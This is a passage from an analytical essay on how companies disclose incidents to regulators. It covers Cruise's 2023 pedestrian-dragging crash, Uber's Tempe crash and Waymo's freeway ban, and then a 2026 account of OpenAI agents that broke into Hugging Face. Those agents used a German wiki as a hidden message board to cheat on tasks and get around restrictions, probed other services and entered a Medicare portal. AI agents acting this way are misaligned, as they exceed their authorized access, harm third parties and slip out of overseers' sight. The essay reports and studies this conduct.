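Most of the conditions for lifting the suspension were about safety. Of the eight items the DMV asked for, five concerned the crash, the cars or Cruise's safety procedures. Two concerned why Cruise had not shared complete footage and what it would change, and one was a copy of everything Cruise had given NHTSA.

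The timing suggests that the disclosure ground also influenced the DMV's decision. The DMV had the full video on 13 October but did not suspend the permits until 11 days later. On 23 October a political consultant told Cruise that the DMV was considering revocation and was "pissed" because its staff did not believe they had been shown the full video. This evidence is weak, because the remark came from the governor's office through the consultant, and 11 days is a reasonable time to spend analyzing a crash.

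The California Public Utilities Commission's case against Cruise was entirely about disclosure. In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), the commission accused Cruise of withholding a full account for 15 days. It also objected to a 24 October blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with the commission, including the full video. The commission did not need to show intent, because under its rules a company can mislead it just by leaving out essential facts.

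Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and asked for mediation or a similar process, which a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (2024) thought "would not be productive". The company later raised its offer to $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and the commission accepted. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum allowed. The commission's original ruling had also cited a law with penalties of up to $100,000 per offense, or up to $1.5 million if each day had counted as a separate offense.

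San Francisco's transport agency had asked for an independent investigation, but the commission declined and relied on the Quinn Emanuel report, according to SFist (2024). The commission was penalizing Cruise for giving an incomplete account, yet it settled the case using a report that Cruise had paid for. It may have trusted the law firm, or it may have had no cheaper way to learn the facts.

NHTSA handled safety and disclosure separately. On 16 October 2023 it opened a safety investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, which covered the October crash and three other incidents. It dealt with Cruise's written reports in a *Consent Order* in September 2024, which left the safety investigation open. Under the order, Cruise paid $1.5 million and agreed to report every 90 days for at least two years on its operations, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures.

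Cruise also had to account for its earlier crash reports. An omission in one report makes omissions in others more likely, which was a reason to check them all. Cruise did so and added missing details to four, which concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

In November 2024, federal prosecutors brought the last case. They charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise admitted the offense and paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge while the company meets certain conditions. It must also run a safety compliance program and report on it each year for three years, or prosecutors can revive the charge. The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing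 the results of its internal investigation, sharing some privileged documents and parting with the employees it held responsible. This cooperation seems to have helped even though it was not a self-report, since Cruise offered it only after learning that the government was investigating.

| Authority | When it received the full video | Sanction | Safety ground | Disclosure ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
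| California DMV | 13 October 2023 | Suspension of both driverless permits | Cars not safe for public operation | Misrepresented and omitted safety information |
| California utilities commission | 19 October 2023 | $112,500 | None | Incomplete account for 15 days and misleading public comments |
| NHTSA | 3 October 2023 | $1.5 million and regular reporting | None (separate investigation) | Dragging missing from two written reports |
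| Federal prosecutors | – | $500,000 and three years of conditions | None | False record made with intent to influence an investigation |

The three payments total about $2.1 million, all for poor disclosure. By comparison, SFist put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million. NHTSA collected the most even though it received the video first, and the utilities commission collected the least after waiting longest for the facts. The agencies' different powers, and their choices about what to punish, explain this better than how badly Cruise treated each of them.

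### Did Cruise intend to mislead?

In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Its best argument was that hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense when Cruise had sent the video to NHTSA and shown it to three city agencies on the same day. But it also reported that employees recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved after the DMV meeting, and that one remembered a remark to the effect that "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reasoned correctly that this relief does not prove anyone had planned to mislead the DMV, but it does suggest that some people knew officials had missed something important and were content to leave it that way.

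Ten months later Cruise admitted to making a false record with intent to influence an investigation. This appears to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, but when Cruise announced the firm's report, it described that finding as applying to the oral briefings of 3 October, whereas the criminal charge concerned a written report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel had already found the omission from the written report hard to reconcile with NHTSA's instructions. "Influence" is also broader than "deceive", and might cover a company that wanted an agency to concentrate on the other driver.

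Still, Quinn Emanuel stated its conclusion about intent more broadly than Cruise's summary did, and Cruise's admission undercuts that conclusion. The admission isn't conclusive, because companies sometimes admit to more than a court would have found in order to avoid a trial. But it was against Cruise's interest, and it followed a criminal investigation by people Cruise had not hired. The admission therefore deserves more weight than the law firm's view of the written reports, though Quinn Emanuel is the better source for who knew what and when.

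The firm also acknowledged that it did not speak to any of the officials who felt misled and could not interview some employees and contractors, including four who had been at the scene. Some of them declined or did not respond after Cruise had laid them off. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out a larger gap. Quinn Emanuel was working for both GM and Cruise, but it quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length and included nothing about GM's. Yet GM's urging finally got the dragging into a written report. Readers can't tell when GM learned of the omission or whether it could have stepped in sooner.

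Smith thought Cruise's worst conduct was toward the public. He believed Cruise had clearly misled people through the press, and that this became intentional at some point. The evidence for that is stronger than for any intent to mislead regulators, because leaders learned that the press statement was incomplete, discussed it, and decided not to change it. Smith also criticized the heavy redactions in the engineering study attached to the report, which concealed even the number of camera views the car could record. He also objected to talk of "restoring" trust, because it assumes that Cruise had earned trust before.

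### What became of Cruise

Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide within days of the suspension and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Fortune, 2024). Its chief executive and another co-founder resigned, nine more people left over the handling of the crash, and in December 2023 the company cut 24% of its workforce. The California DMV still allowed Cruise to test with safety drivers (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), but Cruise paused that testing too. It resumed testing in Arizona in 2024 with people at the wheel (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). In December 2024, less than a month after the criminal settlement, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

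The omission clearly cost Cruise the $2.1 million in payments and probably led to the loss of many of its senior staff. The lost permits, and the end of a company on which GM had spent more than $10 billion, are harder to attribute to it, because a full account on 3 October might also have led to a suspension. At a leadership meeting that afternoon, Cruise's own safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should ground its cars until it had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". A DMV official who had heard the same presentation might well have decided otherwise, and Cruise would then have lost its permits on safety grounds alone, perhaps three weeks earlier. But it would have had only a software fault to correct, and the DMV would have had more reason to believe that Cruise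 had corrected it.

### Uber in Tempe and Waymo on the freeways

Uber's 2018 crash had a worse outcome than Cruise's, but the company's disclosure was not officials' main complaint. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was at the wheel but was not watching the road. Uber stopped its road tests in every city, and within three days the Tempe police released footage from the car's cameras. On 26 March Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there, citing public safety and calling the footage "disturbing and alarming".

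The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone, published its first findings in May 2018. They included damaging facts that Uber had supplied. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, and Uber told investigators that it disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behavior. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the distracted safety driver as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

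An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, though the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber closed its Arizona test program in May 2018. That December, with Pennsylvania's approval, it resumed testing in Pittsburgh at low speeds and with two employees in each car. It sold the self-driving unit two years later.

Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest American robotaxi operator, had its driverless cars barred from California's freeways on 11 November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The state acted after several of the cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It could still operate on city streets, where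 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Case | Harm | Disclosure | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | One death | Uber gave investigators data and damaging facts | Arizona suspended testing after 8 days; no fine or charge against the company |
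| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Life-threatening injuries, begun by another driver | Prompt contact, but the dragging left out | Driverless permits suspended after 22 days; $2.1 million in payments; criminal charge deferred |
| Waymo, California, 2026 | None, according to Waymo | Highway patrol officers were present for part of it | Barred from freeways; city service continued |

The Uber and Waymo cases show that officials will take driverless cars off the road for safety reasons alone. Arizona acted faster against Uber than California did against Cruise, and California restricted Waymo even though nobody had been hurt. Candor doesn't protect a company from such restrictions, nor should it. Of the three companies, only Cruise also faced fines and a criminal charge, although the harm was less than in Uber's Tempe crash and another driver had started the crash.

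Some of that difference comes from the law. In 2018 NHTSA had not yet issued the order that made Cruise report its crash, so Uber had no equivalent report from which it could omit a fact. If Uber had been just as evasive in a phone call to Arizona officials, it might have paid nothing. The time each company spent off the road doesn't show a clear benefit from candor, either. Uber resumed testing after about nine months, and Cruise resumed testing with safety drivers somewhat sooner.

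The safety problems also differed. California could deal with Waymo's failures by closing one type of road to it, but a car that might move with a person trapped underneath is dangerous on any street. Waymo also had a much longer record, with more than 270 million driverless miles to Cruise's roughly five million. In Waymo's own analysis of those miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Highway patrol officers saw some of what Waymo's cars did, so California depended less on the company's account. The case is therefore weak evidence of how officials would have treated a frank or an evasive report.

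Politics may have pushed California toward a harsher response to Cruise. San Francisco was already fighting the spread of robotaxis, and on the day of the suspension *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) applauded the decision and repeated the city's call for the utilities commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion. Arizona's governor, by contrast, had publicly welcomed Uber's test cars after a permit dispute drove them out of California in 2016. The quick suspension in Arizona is more striking because it went against that position, but having welcomed the cars also gave the governor personal reasons to be seen acting firmly once someone had died.

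Cruise and Uber both had troubled records. In August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck. The agency was therefore already worried when it watched the video that October. Uber's record on candor was arguably worse. Four months before the Tempe crash, it had admitted to concealing a data breach that affected 57 million people. Arizona officials had good reason to distrust Uber's account, but they had video of the crash within days and did not need to rely on what the company told them.

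## Disclosing some incidents and not others: OpenAI in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed one serious incident within days but kept quiet about a milder one. Outside researchers later found further activity that the company had described only in part or had not noticed. The Cruise case, by contrast, involved one fact left out of the company's account of a single crash.

The serious incident happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some officials acted before they learned what OpenAI had held back and others acted afterwards, so the case offers some evidence of how selective disclosure affects regulators' trust.

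### Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's announcement

Hugging Face disclosed the incident first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model the agents used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI staff to unusual agent activity in the company's research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

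One day after the alert, OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face that same day and the public a day later. Cruise took 22 days to mention the dragging publicly. But Hugging Face had already found and published the intrusion, and it held a server name that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI's announcement was not really a self-report. If OpenAI had said nothing on 20 July, Hugging Face would probably have identified it soon anyway. The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly, but weaker evidence that it did so on its own initiative.

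OpenAI was frank in several respects. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", named one of the models involved and explained that the company had turned off some safeguards for the test. It was vaguer about timing, writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's notice.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, which made the incident look worse. It also explained that the "pre-release model" in its first announcement was a research prototype it had never planned to release, which made the incident look somewhat better. Corrections in both directions were a good sign, because honest mistakes should sometimes make an incident look better than it was and sometimes worse.

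Two statements in the same update look different in hindsight. OpenAI mentioned, in parentheses, "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations", and wrote that it had found no other activity at the same "level of severity or scale".

The clearest credit OpenAI earned in July came from the victim, Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI included his statement in its own announcement.

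### The August report and the outside review

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report (Fortune, 2026) that included several facts that hurt the company. In late May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later, and the main intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July.

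OpenAI wrote in the report that the leaders handling the July response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, uses "should have" rather than "could have". Outsiders could not otherwise have learned what the staff on call advised on 27 June, so OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it.

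OpenAI had also invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

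The reviewers disclosed the limits of their work. They covered 26 June to 13 July, concentrating on the last week. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation of itself and its planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information beyond the broad scope and terms of the work. The reviewers stated that, except where they noted it, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

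The review was a useful study of agent behavior, and Wijk and colleagues thought it set "an excellent precedent". But it could not show whether OpenAI had disclosed everything relevant. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation would also trace the root causes and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The review therefore did not confirm OpenAI's whole account, as events soon showed.

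### The German wiki

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, were searching the open web for traces of unauthorized agents. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that they found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. OpenAI's agents had used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions. Reuters published the story on 4 September.

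A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison starts on 24 May. A human moderator noticed the posts and began deleting them on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July. Almost all of this happened before the period that METR and Redwood reviewed.

The direct harm was small, since the site was largely dormant and the main known effect was that the moderator lost time. The wiki mattered more as evidence of how early and how widely OpenAI's agents had been acting outside their limits.

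The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting, states that OpenAI learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it secret amid the fallout from Hugging Face. If "weeks" means at least two, OpenAI knew by about 21 August, before it published its technical report.

OpenAI may have known about the wiki much sooner. In a letter to the company, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI became aware by June and cut off the agents' access. Willison also presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. This evidence is weaker, because the edits would also have stopped if a training run had ended, and the July burst suggests that nobody had fully blocked the site. But if the June date is right, OpenAI knew about the wiki before it made any public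 statement about Hugging Face.

*OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September but did not disclose when it had found out. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but as Nolan reports the two statements, this does not address the allegation about executives. However, the allegation comes from anonymous sources, and companies often tell staff not to discuss an open investigation. Some employees might reasonably have felt that as pressure even if nobody meant to hide the incident for good.

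### Was there no standard to follow?

OpenAI argued in its defense that the wiki incident resembled misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. It promised to publish a disclosure framework within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

This argument has some merit, because agents misbehave often in training and a company that published every instance would bury the important ones. Even a critic, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. OpenAI did file a report about the wiki with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

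But OpenAI could answer direct questions without an industry standard. Twenty-nine members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar and including Pat Ryan, sent the company 23 questions on 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In question 18, they asked about other incidents in which agents had affected other companies, for example by breaching internal systems. A narrow reading of that question could exclude posts on a public wiki. In question 13, which is harder to avoid, they asked how many times in the past year an agent had acted outside its authorized boundary, including in training, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone.

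OpenAI replied on 31 August. According to Casar (2026), OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe them or say how many there were. Four days later, Reuters described one of them.

Stan argues that OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds specific instances, and the company's statements that summer largely fit this description. The July update mentioned "a few accounts" without naming the services. In its August summary, OpenAI said that agents often began communicating by leaving notes in an external system, and gave a "hypothetical example" that it called "highly representative" of what it had seen. The reply to Congress included a footnote. As far as anyone knows, each statement was accurate, but none gave outsiders enough information to find the wiki.

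The most serious of these omissions is in the August report, which did not mention that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks coordinating on someone else's wiki. The report included a section on relevant activity before the intrusion, starting in May, and covered the agents' internal message board in detail. A reader trying to work out how early OpenAI could have stopped its agents would also have wanted to know about the wiki. The report described other activity that OpenAI considered unrelated to the July intrusion, such as agents' use of six exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May. OpenAI could argue that the report concerned Hugging Face and the wiki was a separate matter, but including that other activity makes the argument less convincing.

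### The 13 May probing and RubyGems

The next revelation involved an event that OpenAI had partly disclosed in its August report, which said that on 13 May an agent had used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story from mid-September, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that agents had also compromised two user accounts and used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Other researchers who reviewed his findings thought this looked like an attempt to test the network for weaknesses. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing led to a breach or was part of the July incident.

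OpenAI responded that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. The private notification suggests that Hugging Face had not already heard about that activity from OpenAI. Wiedermann-Moeller believes OpenAI failed to detect the probing at the time. OpenAI may still have been unaware of it when it wrote the August report, or it may have known and summarized the event too briefly; public information does not show which. An official who read that "an agent looked for a file" would reach quite different conclusions about how much warning OpenAI had than one who read that "agents tested a company's defenses."

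OpenAI appears not to have known at first that its AI was responsible for malicious activity on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. According to two anonymous sources familiar with the matter, its employees realized this only after the Nightingale Collective, Von Arx's group, found the activity. If the sources are right, OpenAI could not have reported the incident before then.

| Incident | What OpenAI knew before outsiders reported it | What it had disclosed |
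|---|---|---|
| German wiki | That its agents had used the site, for weeks at least | The general type of behavior, but not the incident |
| Probing of 13 May | That an agent had used an exposed credential; possibly no more | The use of the credential, but not the probing |
| RubyGems | Apparently nothing | Nothing |

Only the wiki incident is clear evidence of poor candor. The RubyGems incident raises doubts about OpenAI's monitoring, which the company had already admitted was incomplete. OpenAI had not applied its monitors of agents' written reasoning to the tests that led to the July intrusion. It estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

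However, the three cases can look alike to officials. Each time, an outsider found something OpenAI had not told them, and they had only accounts from the company or anonymous employees of how much it had known.

The chance that others would find out anyway may explain some of OpenAI's choices, but not all of them. Hugging Face already knew about the July intrusion, and outside evaluators already knew about the misbehavior in their tests, which OpenAI described on a page published on 4 August. Nobody outside OpenAI had yet connected the company with a German wiki. A company that discloses only what others are likely to discover, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model, would behave in much this way, but it would not have volunteered the warnings of late May and 27 June.

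### How officials responded

The first legislative response came two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and named the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would let the homeland security secretary order a model shut down after certain incidents (The Next Web, 2026). Few bills are written and introduced within two days, so the sponsors may have already been working on this one.

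On 31 July Representatives Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, also from opposite parties, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), raised questions about "the rigor with which OpenAI secures and monitors its testing environments".

Fifteen state attorneys general then demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), dated 3 August, accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency". In their letter, the attorneys general warned of "an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm" and of possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law (State attorneys general, 2026). They also cited reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, according to Fox Business's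 *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. They asked OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That request, made a month before employees spoke to Reuters about the wiki, suggests the attorneys general thought staff might have more to tell.

The House letter of 10 August complained that OpenAI had "failed to detect" the incident for several days and had not released its logs, and said the incident might have serious implications for national security. On 24 August Alabama, a member of the states' coalition, opened its own investigation with a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) blamed a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Iowa had used nearly the same phrase, with "transparency" in place of "adequate safeguards", which is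 a reason not to read too much into any single official's wording.

Casar's reply to OpenAI on 2 September was mostly about disclosure. He called its answers "insufficient", repeated the demand for logs and listed the questions it had not answered. He also found the outside review inadequate, writing that "six days of supervised access is not public release".

Reuters published the wiki story two days later. Ryan then pointed out on social media that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and Casar asked about similar cases. He promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November.

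Two senators wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Blumenthal, a Democrat, described a campaign by the agents "more sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had disclosed. He asked when the company had learned that its agents were using other websites and why it had not disclosed this. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list of all such incidents.

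Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking stronger action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and objected that the company had "redacted many important details". He also cited recent warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI could kill everyone. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* adds that he criticized OpenAI for giving its outside reviewers limited visibility. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

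The table sorts the main reasons officials gave. A dash means that a reason was not prominent.

| Date | Official step | Harm or danger | Poor safeguards | Poor disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce a bill | AI can evade human control | – | – |
| 31 July | Ogles and Ramirez request a briefing | – | Weak security and monitoring of tests | – |
| 3 August | 15 attorneys general demand records be kept | Risk of irreparable harm | Lack of oversight | Lack of transparency |
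| 10 August | 29 House members send 23 questions | National security | Slow detection | Logs not released |
| 24 August | Alabama issues a subpoena | Access to several networks | Lack of adequate safeguards | – |
| 2 September | Casar rejects OpenAI's answers | – | Flawed isolation of tests | Logs withheld, questions unanswered, narrow review |
| 4 September | *Reuters reports the wiki incident* | | | |
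| 9 September | Hawley opens an inquiry | Existential risk | Tests continued despite warnings | Redactions, limits on reviewers |
| 9 September | Blumenthal sends seven questions | Possible federal crimes | New model harder to monitor | Undisclosed incidents, limits on reviewers |

### Did the later revelations cost OpenAI its credit?

The dates only weakly support the view that OpenAI earned goodwill by coming forward in July and lost it in September. Six of the eight official steps in the table, including the only subpoena, came before the wiki story. Officials from both parties were demanding records and answers within three weeks of the first announcement, when the company had been about as open as it would ever be. They were reacting to agents that had broken into another company without anyone at OpenAI noticing for days, and it is hard to imagine any form of disclosure that would have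 made them ignore that.

Hawley's inquiry came after the wiki story but supports the same view. Axios reports that he was responding to findings in OpenAI's own investigation. His strongest material was OpenAI's decision to continue testing, which he called reckless and which the company had voluntarily disclosed in August.

Casar's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that his complaint was not a response to OpenAI's particular record of disclosure. On 2 September he also rejected Anthropic's answers about its own incidents. Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) shows that both letters called the replies "insufficient" and ended with the same rebuke.

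The best argument for the opposite reading is that scrutiny before 4 September was not all about severity. The attorneys general complained about transparency on 3 August, and the House members complained about missing logs a week later. OpenAI was probably withholding the wiki during at least part of that time. Officials did not know about the wiki, but they could see that the company was answering some questions and avoiding others, and their suspicion turned out to be justified. On this view, the wiki story confirmed a loss of trust that had already begun, so counting the steps before and after the story understates the effect of poor disclosure.

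The questions also changed. In August, about five of the House members' 23 questions dealt with other incidents, and most of the rest were about Hugging Face. Four of Blumenthal's seven dealt with other incidents or with what OpenAI had let its reviewers see. He asked for complete lists of the escapes and of the websites the agents had used, and for an explanation of the review's limits. This is how an official should behave after finding one material omission. However, different people wrote the two letters, and Blumenthal was also arguing for his own bill, which would require independent audits.

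The Senate letters cannot be attributed to the wiki alone, because too much else happened that week. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside review. An Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about extinction, and congressional elections were two months away.

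There is also little sign that officials had given OpenAI credit for coming forward, which it could then lose. Delangue praised its cooperation and the reviewers praised its openness to them, but no official in the table eased a demand because of the disclosure. Officials might have been harsher if OpenAI had stayed silent until Hugging Face named it, but we can't check this because no comparable company did that after a comparable intrusion.

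Severity therefore better explains why officials began investigating OpenAI, while the wiki better explains why Blumenthal would not accept the company's description of how much there was to investigate. This loss of trust was narrower than the popular reading suggests, but it affected how people received OpenAI's later statements. When Reuters reported the 13 May probing, OpenAI could fairly answer that it had already disclosed part of the event. By then, according to Claims Journal, a series of outside discoveries had led lawmakers to ask whether anyone had identified the full extent of the incidents, and a partial disclosure could not answer that question.

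## Late notice of minor incidents: OpenAI in Australia, Anthropic and Google

The German wiki incident did little damage, but OpenAI's silence about it made officials doubt the company's later statements. Other incidents of 2026 also did little known harm, and the companies handled them differently. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach that nobody else had noticed, but waited weeks to do so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported several incidents within about two weeks of finding them, though some had happened months earlier. Google disclosed an incident only after a newspaper asked about it. If coming forward earns a company milder treatment, the effect should be easier to see in these cases, because the harm alone does not seem enough to explain a harsh response.

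### The Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a Medicare website and retrieved data from them. The site belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its public pages let anyone look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models. Before accessing the Medicare data, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

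Much of what outsiders know about the next three months comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. Information Age reports, in a timeline based on these documents, that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The team emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, using an address where the public can report security flaws.

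The email came just under 83 days after the breach. The usual count of 84 uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find and document the incident, then at least another 29 to tell the agency. Part of the second delay may have been justified, because a team that has searched billions of runs probably has many cases to sort through and needs to be sure of its facts before it tells a government that its software broke in. But the email described the agent's actions in a few sentences, and OpenAI could have sent a shorter version in August, marked as preliminary.

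During those 29 days OpenAI also published its report on the Hugging Face intrusion and answered the House members' questions without describing its agents' earlier activities. It had documented the Medicare breach at least 19 days before it answered the House members.

OpenAI's email arrived five days after the wiki story, when it was still 9 September in the United States. The timing may be a coincidence, but by then the company had more reason to think that outsiders would find this breach too. The email was a self-report, but it is weaker evidence of initiative than it would have been in mid-August.

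OpenAI gave the agency a fairly complete account. It wrote that the model had read parts of internal files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence that the model saw patient records or personal information, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The company's first public account was less complete. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that this account covered health statistics and file names but did not confirm that the agent had written anything to the server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public that it had.

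The choice of inbox is partly defensible, because OpenAI's email concerned a "security vulnerability" and a stranger who finds a flaw in a government website should report it to that kind of address. But OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw. Staff who sort such an inbox expect reports of flaws that need fixing, and might not realize that a message is a company's admission that it has broken in.

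### The government's own delay

Services Australia's security staff first saw the email during a daily sweep of the inbox on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began to check the claim after the weekend, gave some of the agency's executives an early warning, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

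About 38 days therefore passed between the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach and the day the prime minister's office learned of it. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those days and the government for nine. The email was unread for only a day and a half of the nine. For the rest, the agency was checking the report or had not yet passed it on. A phone call to a senior official might have saved most of the nine days.

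The government then kept the breach from the public for several more days. The tabled messages show that its staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese made the breach public two days later, Australian time.

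If OpenAI had published an account on 10 September, it would have been more open with the public, but it would also have drawn attention to a flaw that the agency had not yet fixed. During those two weeks, prompt notice to the victim conflicted with prompt notice to the public. There was no such conflict in the 29 days before the email, when OpenAI had told neither the victim nor the public.

### What Australian ministers objected to

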